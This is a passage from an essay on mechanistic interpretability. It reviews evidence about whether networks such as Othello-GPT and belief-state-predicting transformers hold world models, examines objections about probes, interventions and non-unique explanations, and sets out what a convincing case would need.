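- The square is useless now but helps with later predictions, which can draw on the earlier activity.
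- The same weights operate at every point in the game, so a circuit that is useful at one point also runs at others.

For squares that didn't affect the next move, the first influence was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.69 to 2.74 on the study's scale. The second and third were positive, with intervals from 0.55 to 3.05 and from 2.93 to 9.91. This may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that networks often got pieces wrong in ways that didn't change the legal moves.

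### The position and the rules of change

Most of these results concern a state representation. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) says that interpretability researchers now generally use "world model" to mean this kind of representation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits Othello-GPT with a model of the rules as well as the board.

There is some evidence about rules. Nanda and colleagues could read from the network's activity which discs the latest move had flipped. When they removed this signal for one disc, the network's predictions mostly fitted a board on which that disc hadn't flipped, with 0.49 errors on average instead of 1.69. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes that separate legal from illegal moves. The probes also distinguish between illegal moves to an occupied square, those that trap nothing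 and those made out of turn. But the researchers leave for future work whether altering the activity these probes read can make the network break a rule.

Chawla and colleagues come closest to changing the rules themselves. They trained networks on mixtures of Othello and variants of it, including one in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards. They found activity in the middle layers that indicates which game the moves belong to, and they controlled which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening by altering that activity. A matched control edit didn't have this effect.

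This experiment switches between two sets of rules that the network has already learned. It doesn't show that the network predicts the board each available move would produce. A researcher could obtain those predictions, and so calculate a transition function from the network, by adding each legal move to the list in turn and reading the resulting board with a probe. But the network doesn't need to compare future boards to predict which moves are legal now.

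### A structure predicted in advance

In the Othello work, researchers guessed what the network might encode and then looked for it. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues instead calculated from theory what a good predictor should encode. They trained transformers on sequences of symbols generated by small random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer who knew the rules of the process but saw only the symbols would have a belief state, which is the probability it assigns to each hidden state, and would update it after every symbol. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for one process the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

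The researchers calculated this fractal first, then fitted a linear map from the network's activity to the belief states. The fractal appeared in the activity and became clearer as training went on. This is more convincing than finding a simple quantity, because a linear map is unlikely to produce such an intricate pattern unless the activity already contains it.

Another of their processes produces bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where a group begins can't predict the second bit from the first, but has to remember the first to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that the network's activity distinguished belief states that give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. For this process, they had to combine activity from several layers to see the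 full structure.

The Myhill-Nerode argument implies that a perfect predictor must make such distinctions, but not that it must represent them linearly at the current position. The influences that Rofin and colleagues describe may partly explain why the network does so, because training also rewards activity that helps with later predictions. Cao and colleagues summarize follow-up work in which the network reaches its belief state by adding small corrections from each earlier symbol. As with Othello, finding the right state in the network doesn't show that the network updates it one step at a time.

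A belief state describes how things may be now, so these results also concern a state representation. The processes involved no choice of actions. The linear map shows only that the information is present, so showing that the network uses it would still require an intervention.

### Is the intervention test circular?

The argument behind the charge of circularity that Richens and colleagues make against intervention experiments is roughly this:

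1. Researchers require a network's behaviour to change after an edit as it would if the world had changed.
2. This amounts to assuming that the network performs well under interventions.
3. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, a system that performs well under enough interventions has a causal world model.
4. The researchers have therefore assumed the world model they set out to find.

The best reply is to reject step 2, because the researchers are testing for this performance. A doctor who orders a perfectly reliable test for a disease isn't assuming that the patient has it, even though a positive result would prove it. Similarly, the Othello edits could have left the average number of errors near 2.7. If step 3 is right, it only makes a positive result more informative.

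The theorem in step 3 also requires far more than these experiments test. The Othello experiments changed the network's internal representation of one disc and checked which moves it then predicted. A network could pass this test by representing the board and applying a rule for legal moves, without modelling how a move changes the board, so passing doesn't establish that it has a causal world model.

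The charge is fair when researchers choose an encoding because editing it produces the right behaviour, and then cite that behaviour as evidence. In the Othello studies, the probes were trained on true boards, not on the network's responses to edits. The 2022 study did report its results for the starting layer that worked best, but choosing a layer allows much less freedom than searching for an encoding that produces the right behaviour.

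The intervention test is uninformative if the map between a network and an algorithm can be as complicated as one likes. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps passed the test perfectly on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all.

Even a simple map between two sets of internal directions needs a baseline for comparison. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on Othello and on a copy of the game with the names of the squares scrambled. The probe directions for the two games had a similarity of 0.03, which rose to 0.98 when the researchers rotated one set to fit the other. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same fitting, so the match is real but less striking than it first appears. The researchers found better evidence when they rotated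 the network's activity during an ordinary game and its predictions for the scrambled game were nearly perfect.

### Several explanations that pass

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?", a 2025 paper by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, asks whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation. The researchers trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They tried two strategies:

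- **Start from the network.** Find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what logical steps it carries out.
- **Start from an algorithm.** Look for activity that responds to interventions as the algorithm's intermediate steps would.

For one XOR network, the first strategy found 85 circuits that made no errors. They averaged about 536 logical interpretations each, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. The second strategy didn't give a unique answer either, because more than one algorithm passed and a single algorithm could match several parts of the network.

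A made-up network that outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ shows how this can happen. One half checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. The other half checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Each half adds 0.5 to a total when the inputs differ and nothing when they match, and the network outputs 1 if the total is above 0.3. Either half therefore gives the right answers with the other switched off. A researcher looking for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour could find either half, and the algorithm they report would depend on which one they found.

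In this case, the two explanations are compatible but incomplete, and a fuller one would say that the network does both. A stricter test could require an explanation to predict what happens when someone disables any combination of parts. An explanation that mentioned only the first half would fail, because it would predict that disabling that half destroys the behaviour. But stricter tests don't guarantee a unique answer, since different descriptions can make the same predictions.

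Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. Such an explanation may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct one fault, but not for someone asking whether the system has a world model, if only some of the remaining explanations include one.

Explanations that differ in many details can still agree on the point at issue. Any explanation of Othello-GPT has to account for why changing the encoding of one disc changes the predicted moves to fit the new board. Explanations may differ on which neurons calculate the board and whether a compact rule underlies them, but the claim that the network uses a board encoding can be true however those questions are settled.

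It is also unclear how far the XOR numbers carry over to larger networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it gives few chances to rule anything out. Othello has a vast number of positions, which allows much harder tests, but a larger network also has far more possible circuits, too many to check them all.

### What a combined case must contain

Suppose someone claims that a particular network chooses its actions by using a world model. A convincing case would need at least these parts:

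1. **Competence on new tasks.** The network should do well on tasks drawn after training, including some with changed goals or rules. The tasks have to be varied enough that a feasible lookup table or a short rule without a model would fail.
2. **An encoding found independently.** Researchers should locate the encoding without using the outputs they want to explain. A simple probe should read it much better than it reads an untrained network or random labels.
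3. **Edits with predictions made in advance.** The edits should change both the encoded state and the encoded rules of change, and the outputs should change to match. Random edits of the same size should do much worse.
4. **A check on how often the encoding matters.** The network may use other routes for some inputs, as Othello-GPT seems to do late in the game.
5. **A specific rival.** Researchers should name the best explanation that doesn't involve a world model, and find an input or an edit for which it predicts something different.

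Showing that the network also *plans* requires evidence that it predicts the results of several actions before choosing one, and that changing a prediction changes the choice.

The evidence from Othello-GPT meets much of this standard for the weaker claim that the model uses a state representation, but not for the claim that it uses a transition model. The experiments don't show that it predicts the results of moves before those moves appear in its input. To test this, researchers could look for an encoding of the board that a particular move would produce, alter the encoded rule for flipping discs, and check whether the predicted boards for other moves change in the same way.
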